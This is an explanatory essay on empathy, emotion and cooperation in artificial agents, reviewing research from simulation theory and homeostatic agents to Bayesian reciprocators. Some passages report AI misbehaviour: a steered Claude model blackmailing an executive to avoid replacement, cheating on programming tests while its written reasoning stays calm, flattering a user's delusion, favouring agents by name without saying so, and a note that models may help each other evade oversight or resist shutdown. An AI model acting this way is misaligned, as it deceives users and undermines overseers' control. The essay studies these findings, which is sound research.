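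Claude also considered how intervening would affect other conversations. In the setting where one agent insulted another, the researchers told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened. In three of six conversations, Claude always intervened when the number was zero or one, but the rate fell to 68 per cent at ten, 48 per cent at thirty and 18 per cent at two hundred. In the other three, it intervened at least 80 per cent of the time regardless of the number. So in at least some cases, Claude avoided the innumeracy that Bloom complains of and weighed one visible victim against the number of conversations that would go unreviewed.

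Claude also voiced more concern about larger models when it designed experiments on 66 different models. The rank correlation between concern and size was 0.86, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly. After accounting for size, a model's capability made no further difference. In one case, Claude reasoned that lying to a model with half a billion parameters "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". Cassel and colleagues think showing more concern for larger models could be reasonable if they are more likely to have a welfare to consider.

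The effect of names is harder to defend. In the purchasing task, Claude had enough money to buy everything on its own list, while the other agent had no money. Claude could usually buy everything on the other agent's list by giving up one of its own items. The researchers varied both the model Claude dealt with and the name Claude saw.

| Actual model | Shown as Claude | Shown as GPT |
|---|---|---|
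| Claude | 59% | 15% |
| GPT | 51% | 26% |

Claude gave money to GPT labelled as Claude in 51 per cent of sessions, but to another copy of Claude labelled as GPT in only 15 per cent. Its decisions depended heavily on the name and hardly at all on which model it was actually dealing with. While deciding, Claude usually wrote that it was giving because this was efficient, or refusing because it needed to focus on its task. It rarely mentioned the other agent's name, so someone reading only these explanations would not have known that the name mattered.

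This apparent partiality may not reflect greater concern for the other agent. The two agents were buying for the same department, so a model that cared only about the department would also give up one item to get six or eight. In a further set of sessions, the researchers obtained summaries of Claude's reasoning. In 10 of 40, Claude appeared to say that the other agent's identity had influenced its decision, for example because two copies of the same model could trust each other or were not really competing. If that explains the result, the name affects whom Claude treats as being on its side, and the result tells us little about whose welfare Claude values.

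Cassel and colleagues therefore say that they measured only apparent welfare regard. A model might help because it has learned to follow human manners, because it is generally helpful or because it avoids anything that resembles distress. It might also be doing its job. The model that monitored conversations had instructions to keep them healthy, which is a reason to stop insults even for a model with no interest in the victim. In another resource-sharing task, Claude gave almost every time when its instructions made it responsible for all the agents, and almost never when they made it responsible for one service. (Whatever the cause, models that help each other may also help each other evade human oversight.)

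A modified purchasing task could test for concern more directly. If the two agents worked for rival firms, giving money away would no longer serve a common employer. To do it, Claude would have to act against its own firm's interests, and most firms would not want an assistant that did so.

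## Whether an agent needs emotions of its own

None of the agents described so far had to feel anything. They inferred other people's emotions from evidence, and those that gave weight to a partner's payoff did so because a designer had put a number into a formula. Many people think that such a machine could never really understand grief or shame. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People understand what others feel by partly reproducing it in themselves.
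2. Whatever lacks the relevant states cannot reproduce them.
3. So a machine without emotions can at best imitate understanding.

The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is only about people, and a machine may do the same task differently. People judge distance partly by comparing the views from their two eyes, for example, but a range-finder times a pulse of light. The argument also needs the claim that reproducing a feeling is the only way to understand it, which is false if people sometimes understand a feeling without reproducing it.

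### Simulation or theory

In the 1980s the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman proposed that people use their own minds as models of other people's. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about two travellers who both reached the airport half an hour late. One traveller's flight had left on time, and the other's had left only five minutes before they arrived. Asked which traveller would be more upset, 96 per cent chose the one who had just missed the flight.

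According to simulation theory, Ben imagines missing each flight, lets his own mind react, and attributes the reactions to the travellers. Goldman thought Ben has to notice what he feels before he can attribute it. Gordon thought Ben could skip this step by imagining that he is the traveller, instead of imagining himself in the traveller's place.

On the rival view, Ben applies general knowledge he has picked up since childhood, including the rule that near misses hurt more, and he can do this without feeling any disappointment himself. Psychologists call this view the theory theory because it holds that people reason about minds much as they reason about why ice melts.

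Some of the mistakes people make about others are easier to explain if people simulate what others feel. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym about hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised were more likely than those who had not yet started to say that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger. If people relied on a general theory of how hikers feel, their own thirst should not change their answers, though it might do so simply by bringing thirst to mind.

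Other mistakes support the theory theory. In an experiment by Ellen Langer, office workers who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted more than four times as much money to sell it as workers who had simply been given one. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that people who hear about this experiment don't expect the difference. If they were using their own minds to simulate the workers, they should expect it, since their minds presumably work the same way. Defenders of simulation reply that imagining a ticket is a poor substitute for holding one, so the simulation starts from the wrong input.

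The best evidence for simulation comes from brain damage. Calder and colleagues (2000) described a man who felt less disgust than other people after damage to the insula and nearby brain areas, and who also had trouble recognising disgust in faces and voices. A woman known as S.M., who lost both amygdalae to a rare disease, hardly ever feels fear and is bad at recognising it in faces. If people recognised fear only from what they know about it, they should still recognise it after losing the feeling, just as someone who loses their sense of smell still knows that roses are fragrant. Goldman therefore took these cases to show that people recognise an emotion with the same mechanisms that produce it.

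But Adolphs and colleagues (2005) found that S.M. had trouble recognising fear because she seldom looked at people's eyes, which show fear most clearly. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as other people. This instruction is unlikely to have restored her ability to feel fear, so it seems she could recognise it without reproducing it.

People who have never felt physical pain are a closer parallel to the machine. Danziger and colleagues (2006) tested twelve people born unable to feel it. The patients judged how much pain a face showed about as well as other people did, but tended to underestimate the pain of an injury when they could not see the victim's reaction. Having felt pain therefore seems to help most when there is little other evidence. However, these patients had felt sadness and fear and may have drawn on those, so the study does not show how well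 something with no feelings at all would do.

Goldman came to accept that people use both methods, and this view fits the evidence best. On this view, the first premise is true of some of our understanding, but the claim that there is no other way is probably false.

### An agent with something at stake

In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) focus more on how a machine will behave than on whether it understands. They argue that most work on artificial empathy reproduces only the cognitive part of empathy or its outward expression, and that a machine with nothing more would behave like a sociopath. In their view, a machine should also be vulnerable, so that things can go well or badly for it.

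Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, describes a proposed program that would treat certain internal variables as its health and try to keep them in balance. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who worked on the proposal, says that an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". His colleague Jonas Kaplan argues against relying on rules, because a machine flexible enough to do useful things that nobody anticipated can also cause unanticipated harm.

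Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a version of this idea in simulations. They based the simplest one on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two agents, the Possessor and the Partner, each have high or low energy. An agent's energy drops from high to low with a probability of 0.1 per time step and stays low until the agent eats. Only the Possessor can reach the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to the Partner.

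The Possessor tries to reduce its drive, a number that measures how far it is from a healthy state. The drive is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when its energy is high, and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when its energy is low. In one condition, the Possessor could see the Partner's energy but had no stake in it. In another, it could not see the Partner's energy, but part of the Partner's drive counted as its own:

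D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. If the Possessor eats, its energy is certain to stay high. If it passes the food, its energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping, which adds an average of 0.29 to its own drive at the next step. The Partner's drive falls by 2.94, and half of that, 1.47, outweighs the 0.29. Passing is therefore worthwhile only with the shared drive, however clearly the Possessor sees that the Partner is hungry. If both have low energy, the Possessor gains more by feeding itself first.

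After learning, Possessors that could see the Partner's need but did not share its drive rarely fed it. Those that only shared its drive fed it often, whether or not it was hungry. Those with both abilities fed it mainly when it was hungry.

In a further experiment, the Possessor could not see the Partner's energy directly. Each agent displayed an expression, a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned to infer energy from expressions by comparing its own expressions with its own energy, then applied this to the Partner. This is close to simulation theory, and it worked because both agents expressed their states in the same way. A robot that learned to recognise a low battery from its own battery light could not use this to read Ana's face.

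The table shows how many time steps the pair survived in a version where the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor.

| What the Possessor had | Trained to read expressions | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the Partner only | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Shared drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

An agent that starts at its ideal energy level and never eats would last about 333 steps, so Possessors with only information left the Partner to starve. Sharing the Partner's drive helped even when the Possessor misread the Partner's expressions. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and could not fully explain it.

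These results do not show that the Possessor needed anything at stake itself. Yoshida and Man call the shared drive affective empathy, but mathematically it is a weight on another's welfare, like the weight w in the prisoner's dilemma. Every Possessor also had its own energy to look after, so the experiments never tested a Possessor without needs. The formula suggests that one would do even better by the Partner. With no drive of its own to protect, it would lose nothing by passing the food. (Man also worked on the proposal by Christov-Moore and colleagues, so this was not an independent test.)

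Those who think inference is enough can therefore agree that the sociopath lacks something important but deny that it is vulnerability. An agent can infer what Ana feels from her situation and behaviour, and if it gives weight to her welfare, it has a reason to act on what it infers. Vulnerability also has a drawback, since an agent that tries to protect its own health has a reason to resist being switched off. Crable makes the related point that threatening AI with shutdown might only encourage it to avoid being caught.

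Inference does not settle where the weight comes from. In a small simulation, a designer can write it down. In the open-ended situations Kaplan has in mind, somebody has to specify what counts as harm to Ana, and a machine with needs of its own might have a useful starting point. Its needs would have to resemble hers, though, because caring about its own battery would not help it understand why she minds a stranger reading her letters.

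### Feeling an emotion and having a state that does its work

The second premise is ambiguous. Fear feels like something, but it also interrupts what someone is doing, draws their attention to the danger and prepares them to run. A state in a machine could serve the same function whether or not the machine felt anything.

If "the relevant states" are felt emotions, the best case for the premise is an analogy with colour. A person born blind can learn that ripe tomatoes are red and that red is closer to orange than to blue, but still not know what it is like to see red. Similarly, a machine might know everything that grief makes people do and still not know what grief is like. That may well be right, but the machine could still use what it knows to predict that a widow will dread her wedding anniversary and to suggest that her son phone her that day. Feeling grief would matter to whether the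 machine shares hers, which is a separate question from whether it can understand enough to help.

If the relevant states are those that function as emotions, the premise is nearly true by definition, since nothing can reproduce a state it cannot have. But then we can't assume that machines lack such states. Designers have built some deliberately, and researchers have found others in a language model that nobody designed to have them.

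### BayesAct: acting to keep events in character

*Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) introduced BayesAct, a program based on a sociological theory called affect control theory. The theory holds that people in a culture share feelings about roles and actions, and try to behave so that events confirm these feelings. For example, advising a student fits how people feel about professors, but a professor who yells at a student seems less nice and less powerful than a professor should, and people find the mismatch unpleasant.

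The theory locates each role and action on three scales that run from −4.3 to 4.3: how good it is, how powerful and how active. Researchers get the numbers from surveys. They put a professor at (1.7, 1.8, 0.5) and a student at (1.8, 0.7, 1.2), so people think of the two as about equally nice but of the professor as more powerful. The mismatch, called deflection, is

D = Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − τᵢ)²

Here f is the usual feeling about each role and action, τ is the impression the event created, and the weights w are usually 1.

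In *Deliberative and Affective Reasoning*, Hoey, Sheikhbahaee and MacKinnon (2019) give the example of a doctor who talks down to another doctor. People normally rate a doctor's power at 3.0, but the event lowers the impression of the second doctor's power to −0.1. The difference of 3.1, squared, adds 9.6 to the deflection. In this theory, an emotion is the difference between the usual feeling about a person and the current impression of them, on all three scales. The second doctor looks exasperated, so the first can see what has gone wrong and repair it by making up with her.

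BayesAct treats the roles as uncertain and updates its beliefs about them from observed behaviour. If a doctor harasses a patient, the program can try to restore the expected pattern or revise its beliefs about what kind of person the doctor is. It also has ordinary goals, so it chooses actions by combining a reward for progress with a penalty for deflection. A tutoring program, for instance, decides both which exercise to set and how to set it. Commanding a student scores −0.1 for goodness and suggesting scores 1.8, so the same exercise can fit or violate the program's estimate of its relationship with the student, depending on how it is set.

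The gap between expected and actual treatment serves some of the functions of an emotion. It signals that something is wrong, points to a remedy and changes what the agent does. The program predicts a person's reactions by swapping the roles in the equations it uses for its own. This resembles simulation, but the equations are also a theory because they summarise surveys of what people think. Simulation and theory, the two accounts of how people understand each other, are therefore hard to tell apart in a machine that uses one set of equations for both parties.

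These feelings can support cooperation. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) explains that if an agent sees itself and its partner as friends, the action with the least deflection will probably be a good one, and so closer to cooperating than to an action like abandoning the partner, which scores −2.3 for goodness. The program still chooses its final move by total reward, so a large enough gain from defecting could outweigh the friendship.

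Hoey and colleagues also expect BayesAct agents to rely more on shared feelings when the outcome is hard to predict, and so to cooperate more in unpredictable social dilemmas than in predictable ones. They cite an experiment in which people cooperated more when risks were hard to judge, but they did not test the prediction on the program.

Acting in keeping with a role is also different from caring about others. An agent that believed it was a bully would reduce its deflection by bullying. BayesAct behaves well only if the role it believes it has is a good one and the culture's feelings about the other person are fair.

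### Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion-related states that Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have developed during training, without anyone writing equations for them. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. The stories had to avoid the word and its close synonyms.

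They then fed the stories back to the model and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For each emotion, they averaged the activations across its stories, starting from the fiftieth token (a word or part of a word), and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral conversations. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to an emotion.

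The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation, not just to emotional words. In a user's message about taking a painkiller, raising the dose from safe to dangerous made the "afraid" vector more active, although the rest of the message stayed the same. By itself, this shows only that the model recognises frightening situations, as a good reader would.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations or subtracting it while the model is working. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, the model has to add up a list of numbers faster than any legitimate program could. It can cheat with a shortcut that works on the test lists but gives wrong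 answers on many others. The table shows the results for steering at a strength of 0.05, or 5 per cent of the usual size of the activations.

| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when steered strongly towards it. The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

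Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so steering doesn't just disrupt the model and make it behave badly. Its effect depends on which vector the researchers add. It is less clear how much the vectors matter without steering. The "desperate" vector was more active in versions of the blackmail scenario that led to more blackmail, but there were only six versions, and other features of the prompts may explain both the vector's activity and the blackmail.

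The effect may not show in what the model writes. When the researchers steered the model towards desperation, it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. When they steered it away from calm, its text included capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat.

A pleasant state can also do harm. Steering towards "loving" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from it made the model harsher. When a user believed his paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but the model steered towards "loving" told him he might have extraordinary intuition. This matches the earlier finding that models trained to be warm make more errors, and is a reason to doubt that affectionate states would make an agent a better friend.

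### Whose emotion the model represents

A cooperative agent also has to keep its own state separate from other people's. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a person and an assistant, randomly assigning an emotion to each. They extracted separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's.

The model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. The vectors for the speaker's anger and the listener's anger were nearly at right angles, so they had almost nothing in common. But the distinction depends on who is speaking, not on which of them is the machine. The vector for the speaker's anger was very similar whether the speaker was the assistant or a person. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the assistant and the person with characters called Person 1 and Person 2.

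The model therefore uses the same representations for its own character's emotions as for anyone else's. Simulation theory would partly predict this, but the order of learning is reversed. On Goldman's account, people start from their own feelings and use them to understand others. The model first learned to predict what angry or frightened people write, then applied that knowledge when Anthropic trained it to play an assistant. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares it to a method actor, whose beliefs about what a character feels affect the performance.

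The vectors also differ from human emotions in how long they last. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mainly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. The classifier did better than chance on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The model may have no lasting emotional state, or it may recover the emotion from earlier parts of the conversation when needed.

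The researchers say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on these internal representations. They decline to conclude that Claude feels anything, or that its representations work as emotions do in the brain. They also leave open whether the lack of a lasting state matters, and whether the model has representations of the assistant's emotions that they did not find. Their evidence is enough to undermine the second premise only if that premise concerns states that play an emotion's functional role, rather than felt emotions.

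### Machine replies that people find empathic

People often prefer a machine's written medical advice to a doctor's, even if the machine can only imitate understanding. In a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Ayers and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 195 questions that doctors had already answered on a public internet forum. Health professionals rated both sets of replies without being told who had written them. They judged 45 per cent of ChatGPT's replies to be empathetic or very empathetic, compared with about 5 per cent of the doctors'.

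Later studies have mostly had similar results. A 2025 review by Howcroft and colleagues found that people rated chatbots as more empathic than health professionals in 13 of 15 comparisons, nearly all of them based on written text.

The ratings show that a machine without human feelings need not sound cold. They are a poor comparison of the doctors' and ChatGPT's abilities, though, because the doctors were volunteers on a forum and their replies averaged 52 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211. A tired doctor who writes "see someone about this today" may have fully understood the patient's fear. The raters also hadn't asked the questions themselves, so they could judge how caring a reply sounded but not whether it had helped.

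Such ratings also can't show whether there is understanding behind the words. An excellent imitation would get high ratings too, so they are about as likely with understanding as without it. Accuracy is a better test of cognitive empathy. In *CAREBench*, the best models were slightly better than human strangers at predicting how people had seen events in their own lives. A machine that can do this for people it has never met has some knowledge of what they think and feel, even if it has no feelings of its own. Whether it cares about them is a separate question. Kind words alone are not enough to establish that it does, as the study of welfare regard between language models also found.

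People seem to want more than accurate and caring words. Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written replies but told some of them that a person had written the reply. Those people found it more empathic and supportive than people who thought it came from an AI. The wording was no better, so they must have also valued believing that another person had felt something for them or taken the trouble to answer.

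## Whether understanding others leads agents to cooperate

Whether or not an agent feels anything, one might expect it to cooperate more as it gets better at understanding others. Take the two robots in the shared flat, each of which would rather save its battery than do the washing-up. If neither robot can tell whether the other will ever take a turn, both may leave the dishes in the sink. The case for expecting them to do better once they understand each other runs as follows:

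1. Cooperation in a social dilemma pays if an agent can tell cooperators from exploiters.
2. An agent that models its partners' intentions can tell them apart better than an agent that copies their last move.
3. So agents that model intentions will cooperate more.

The argument is about social dilemmas. When agents already share a goal, as in the cooking games, reading each other's intentions mainly helps them avoid doing the same job twice.

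### What it is worth to recognise a cooperator

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, recognising a cooperator gives a selfish agent no reason to cooperate, as the background section showed. Recognition can benefit the agent if the game continues. Suppose there is a 7 in 8 chance of another round after each one, so a game lasts eight rounds on average. Half of all partners always defect. The other half retaliate, meaning they cooperate until you defect and then defect for good. The table shows your average total score, using the payoffs from the background section.

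| How you play | Partner who retaliates | Partner who always defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | 24 | 7 | 15.5 |
| Know the partner's type from the start and respond to it | 24 | 8 | 16 |

Telling the two types apart is useful, since always defecting earns only 10. But a selfish agent that recognised a partner who cooperates unconditionally would exploit them, because it would score 40 by defecting and only 24 by cooperating. The first premise therefore holds only for partners whose cooperation depends on the agent's own.

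Copying the partner's last move does almost as well as perfect knowledge. It loses one point in the first round against a defector and nothing otherwise, so a model of the partner's mind could add at most half a point on average. Copying does much worse when moves can go wrong. If one of two copying players defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, the first copies that, and they take turns exploiting each other until another accident changes the pattern. Any advantage from modelling intentions is most likely to appear in games where such accidents happen.

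### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that cooperates with others to the extent that it thinks they are like itself. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. The value it places on an outcome is

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Bᵢⱼ × Rⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player j, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability the agent assigns to j also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. The sum runs over all other players. The weight on j's payoff therefore changes with the evidence that j is a Bayesian Reciprocator, whereas the weight w in the discussion of empathic concern was fixed, which left an agent using it open to exploitation.

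After each move, the agent updates its belief about the mover with Bayes' rule:

new B(type) ∝ P(move | type, game, the mover's own beliefs) × old B(type)

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to pay 1 so that the other receives 3, or to keep the money. Giving is worth −1 + 3B to a reciprocator, so it gives when B is above 1/3.

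Suppose Ana is a reciprocator and thinks there is a 0.50 chance that Ben is one too, a 0.25 chance that he is selfish and a 0.25 chance that he is an altruist, who values everyone's payoff equally. Each of them has a 10 per cent chance of doing the opposite of what they intend. Ben moves first. He intends to give if he is an altruist or a reciprocator who starts with the same beliefs about Ana, and to keep if he is selfish.

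| Ben's type | Ana's belief before | Chance that he gives | Her belief if he keeps | Her belief if he gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Selfish | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Altruist | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

If Ben keeps, the weights are 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05 for a reciprocator, 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for a selfish player and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for an altruist. They add up to 0.30, so the probability that he is a reciprocator is 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17. That is below 1/3, so Ana keeps on her turn. If he gives, the probability is about 0.64, so she gives too.

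So far Ana has acted like a player who copies the last move, but the two differ when Ben's "keep" was an accident. Ana can't know this, so she keeps, and Ben has to interpret her move. A selfish player would keep with a probability of 0.9, as would a reciprocator who had just seen him keep, while an altruist would keep only by mistake. His belief that she is a reciprocator therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.64, and he gives. Her belief about him then rises back to 0.50, which is enough for her to give as well. Two copying players would have gone on keeping until one of them made another mistake.

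Ben takes a risk by giving, since there is still a 0.32 chance that Ana is selfish. If she is, she will probably keep again. A reciprocator would have no reason to keep after his gift, so his belief that Ana is a reciprocator falls to 0.18 and he stops giving, having lost one point.

### Common knowledge instead of endless recursion

To interpret Ana's move, Ben had to work out what she believed about him, which depended on what she thought he believed about her, and so on without end. Designers usually stop after a fixed number of levels. Each level still multiplies the possibilities (see the section on perspective-taking), and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add that the beliefs can become unstable.

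Their agent instead keeps one set of beliefs for each group of players who have watched the same events. Ana and Ben have both seen every move, and each assumes the other has too. Ben therefore estimates what an outsider who had watched the same moves would believe about him, and uses that estimate (0.17) as Ana's belief. Both players use the same set of beliefs to model each other, so neither needs further levels of beliefs about beliefs.

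An agent needs only one set of beliefs for the whole population if every player sees every move. When different moves have different witnesses, it needs a set for each combination of witnesses that occurs, up to 2ᴺ sets for N players, or 1,024 for ten.

The shortcut fails when two players wrongly think they have seen the same thing. If Ana misses Ben's gift because she is looking at her phone, he will expect her to think well of him and will misread her next move.

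### Which players survive

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then simulated evolution. In each generation of their main simulation, ten players interacted, then one copied another's type. High earners were more likely to be copied, and occasionally a player switched type at random. A program drew new costs, benefits and options for every decision, so no two decisions were alike and a rule such as "copy the last move" could not be applied.

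Selfish players did best when pairs met for fewer than three decisions, but reciprocators were the most common type when pairs met for three or more. With nine decisions per pair, reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players as long as fewer than about 30 per cent of actions went wrong.

Reciprocators could also thrive when no two players ever met twice, provided enough of their actions were public. They learned about a stranger by watching how the stranger treated others, without needing new rules. Watching also helped them recognise altruists, who kept giving to players known to be selfish. In this setting, reciprocators could cope when more than 20 per cent of actions were accidental, but selfish players took over when 7.5 per cent of observations were wrong. This difference makes sense given the shortcut, because an accidental move misleads everyone in the same way, whereas a wrong observation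 gives players different beliefs without their knowing it.

The Bayesian Reciprocator was compared directly with copying in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where its competitors included tit-for-tat, a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes forgives, and a strategy that repeats its last move if the result was good and otherwise switches. It was the most common player in nearly all the conditions tested. The simpler cooperative strategies broke down once more than 10 per cent of moves went wrong, while the reciprocator still came out ahead at two or three times that rate. This is good evidence for the second premise in games where accidents are frequent.

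The contest favoured the reciprocator in two ways. Its initial beliefs covered every type of player in the tournament, and its selfish rivals considered only the payoff of the current move, so none of them cooperated at first to gain its trust. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can imitate a reciprocator without adopting its behaviour, but an impostor only has to do so until the stakes are high enough to make defecting worthwhile.

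The simulations are weaker support for the conclusion that understanding produces cooperation, because the Bayesian Reciprocator differs from a selfish player in its goals as well as its ability to infer. A selfish player that can read others equally well but considers one move at a time will still keep every time, because giving reduces its own payoff by 1 and it places no value on what the other player receives. Albarracin and colleagues found the same result when they set the weight on the partner's payoff to zero.

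Better understanding can even make a reciprocator less generous. Suppose Ben, a reciprocator, has kept and Ana gives to him anyway. Another reciprocator would have been unlikely to do that, so Ben now thinks there is a 0.75 chance that she is an altruist and only a 0.17 chance that she is a reciprocator. He will take her gifts without returning them for as long as he believes this. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values the welfare of only those it recognises as its own type.

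### When people can see what a partner intended

People also respond to intentions in games where moves can go wrong. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Some players saw only what their partner had done, while others also saw what the partner had meant to do. The table shows how often people cooperated when cooperating gave the partner 1.5 times or 4 times what it cost the player.

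| Benefit relative to cost | Only moves visible | Intentions visible too | No reversed moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Letting players see their partners' intentions restored cooperation to roughly the level of a game without accidental moves. When a partner's intention and actual move differed, players' next choice matched the intention 82 per cent of the time.

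Players still gave some weight to results. Where cooperating brought a small benefit, Rand and colleagues estimated that about 15 per cent of players treated an accidental defection much like a real one. Where the benefit was large, about 19 per cent forgave a partner whose attempted defection accidentally produced cooperation. Results seem to matter more when two people meet only once. Rand and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which 59 per cent of participants rewarded someone whose good intention had led to a good result, but only 28 per cent did so when it had led to a bad one.

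The experiment shows that knowing a partner's intentions is valuable, but the computer displayed those intentions, so players didn't have to infer them. Some of the comparison data also came from earlier sessions that matched players by a different procedure. Players who saw only moves tended to use strategies with longer memories and to overlook a first defection, which Rand and colleagues think was partly an attempt to work out what the partner had meant. These players still cooperated less than those who could see their partner's intentions.

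An obvious remedy is to let people say what they meant. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) tested this in a similar game. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally. The messages raised cooperation when cooperating brought a large benefit and reduced it when the benefit was small. A claim about an intention is only evidence of it, and weaker evidence when the speaker gains more from being believed than from cooperating.

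### Cooperation without a model of the partner's mind

Agents may be able to cooperate without inferring each other's intentions. In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Morozov and Feigel (2026) found that high levels of cooperation can evolve as long as a player's willingness to cooperate varies with some feature of the opponent, such as its appearance or usual behaviour. Their model has no family ties, neighbourhoods or explicit rule for returning favours.

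A shopkeeper who gives credit to some customers and refuses others meets this condition if she treats each of them consistently, even if she has no view about what they are thinking. She does have to recognise them, because the mechanism requires players to identify the same opponent over multiple encounters, so it would not help two strangers who meet once.

Cooperation is not guaranteed in this model either. *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, an AlphaGalileo announcement from the researchers' universities, describes two simulated populations followed for 2,000 generations. One wavered at first, then became almost completely cooperative and stayed that way even as new selfish mutants appeared. The other became selfish. According to the announcement, thousands of simulations repeatedly led to highly cooperative populations, and Feigel says that cooperation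 can emerge without "elaborate rules or sophisticated cognition".

This finding shows that a population can reach high levels of cooperation without modelling intentions to distinguish partners, which weakens the case for theory of mind as an explanation of cooperation in general. Cells and insects, which presumably model nobody's intentions, may cooperate through a similar mechanism. The finding is still compatible with the claim that modelling intentions distinguishes partners better than copying does. A model like the one Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built is more useful to a person or robot that deals with many partners, makes mistakes and faces a new situation every day.

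Two other studies of evolving strategies suggest that the advantage of inference depends on the competition. In *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025), two players shared a resource that was either rich or depleted, and any defection depleted a rich resource. The inferring player estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate after a cooperation and after a defection, in each state of the resource. It then adopted the most probable estimate as its own strategy, so it copied the partner's general disposition instead of the last move.

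This player raised cooperation and kept the resource rich for longer. But Patra and colleagues claim that the player dominates only in populations without ordinary tit-for-tat, the strategy that inference is supposed to improve on.

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, compared 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Those with long memories and complicated behaviour did better than many strategies that excel in contests between two players. The strategies that were best at keeping newcomers out had evolved a "handshake", a pattern of moves for recognising their own kind. For example, a strategy might open with cooperate, defect, cooperate, and then cooperate only with partners that did the same. Like the Bayesian Reciprocator, such a strategy favours its own kind, but it does so by checking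 the opening moves, without modelling what its partner wants.

### Using what one understands to take more

Understanding others can also reduce cooperation. In *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) asked people in groups to consider the other members' point of view. This led them to say they deserved a smaller share, but in competitive settings they took more.

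Thinking about what rivals have in mind leads people to expect selfish behaviour and to protect themselves by being selfish first, which the researchers call reactive egoism. Suppose four fishing crews share a lake with few fish left. A captain who thinks hard about the other three may realise that they are also tempted to overfish, and so put out extra nets before they do.

An agent that gave others' payoffs a fixed weight would not react this way, because in the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating with a defector takes less concern for others than cooperating with a cooperator. The captain behaves more like a reciprocator, an agent that cares less about others when it believes they are selfish. If she expects others to be more selfish than they are, she starts the race she feared.

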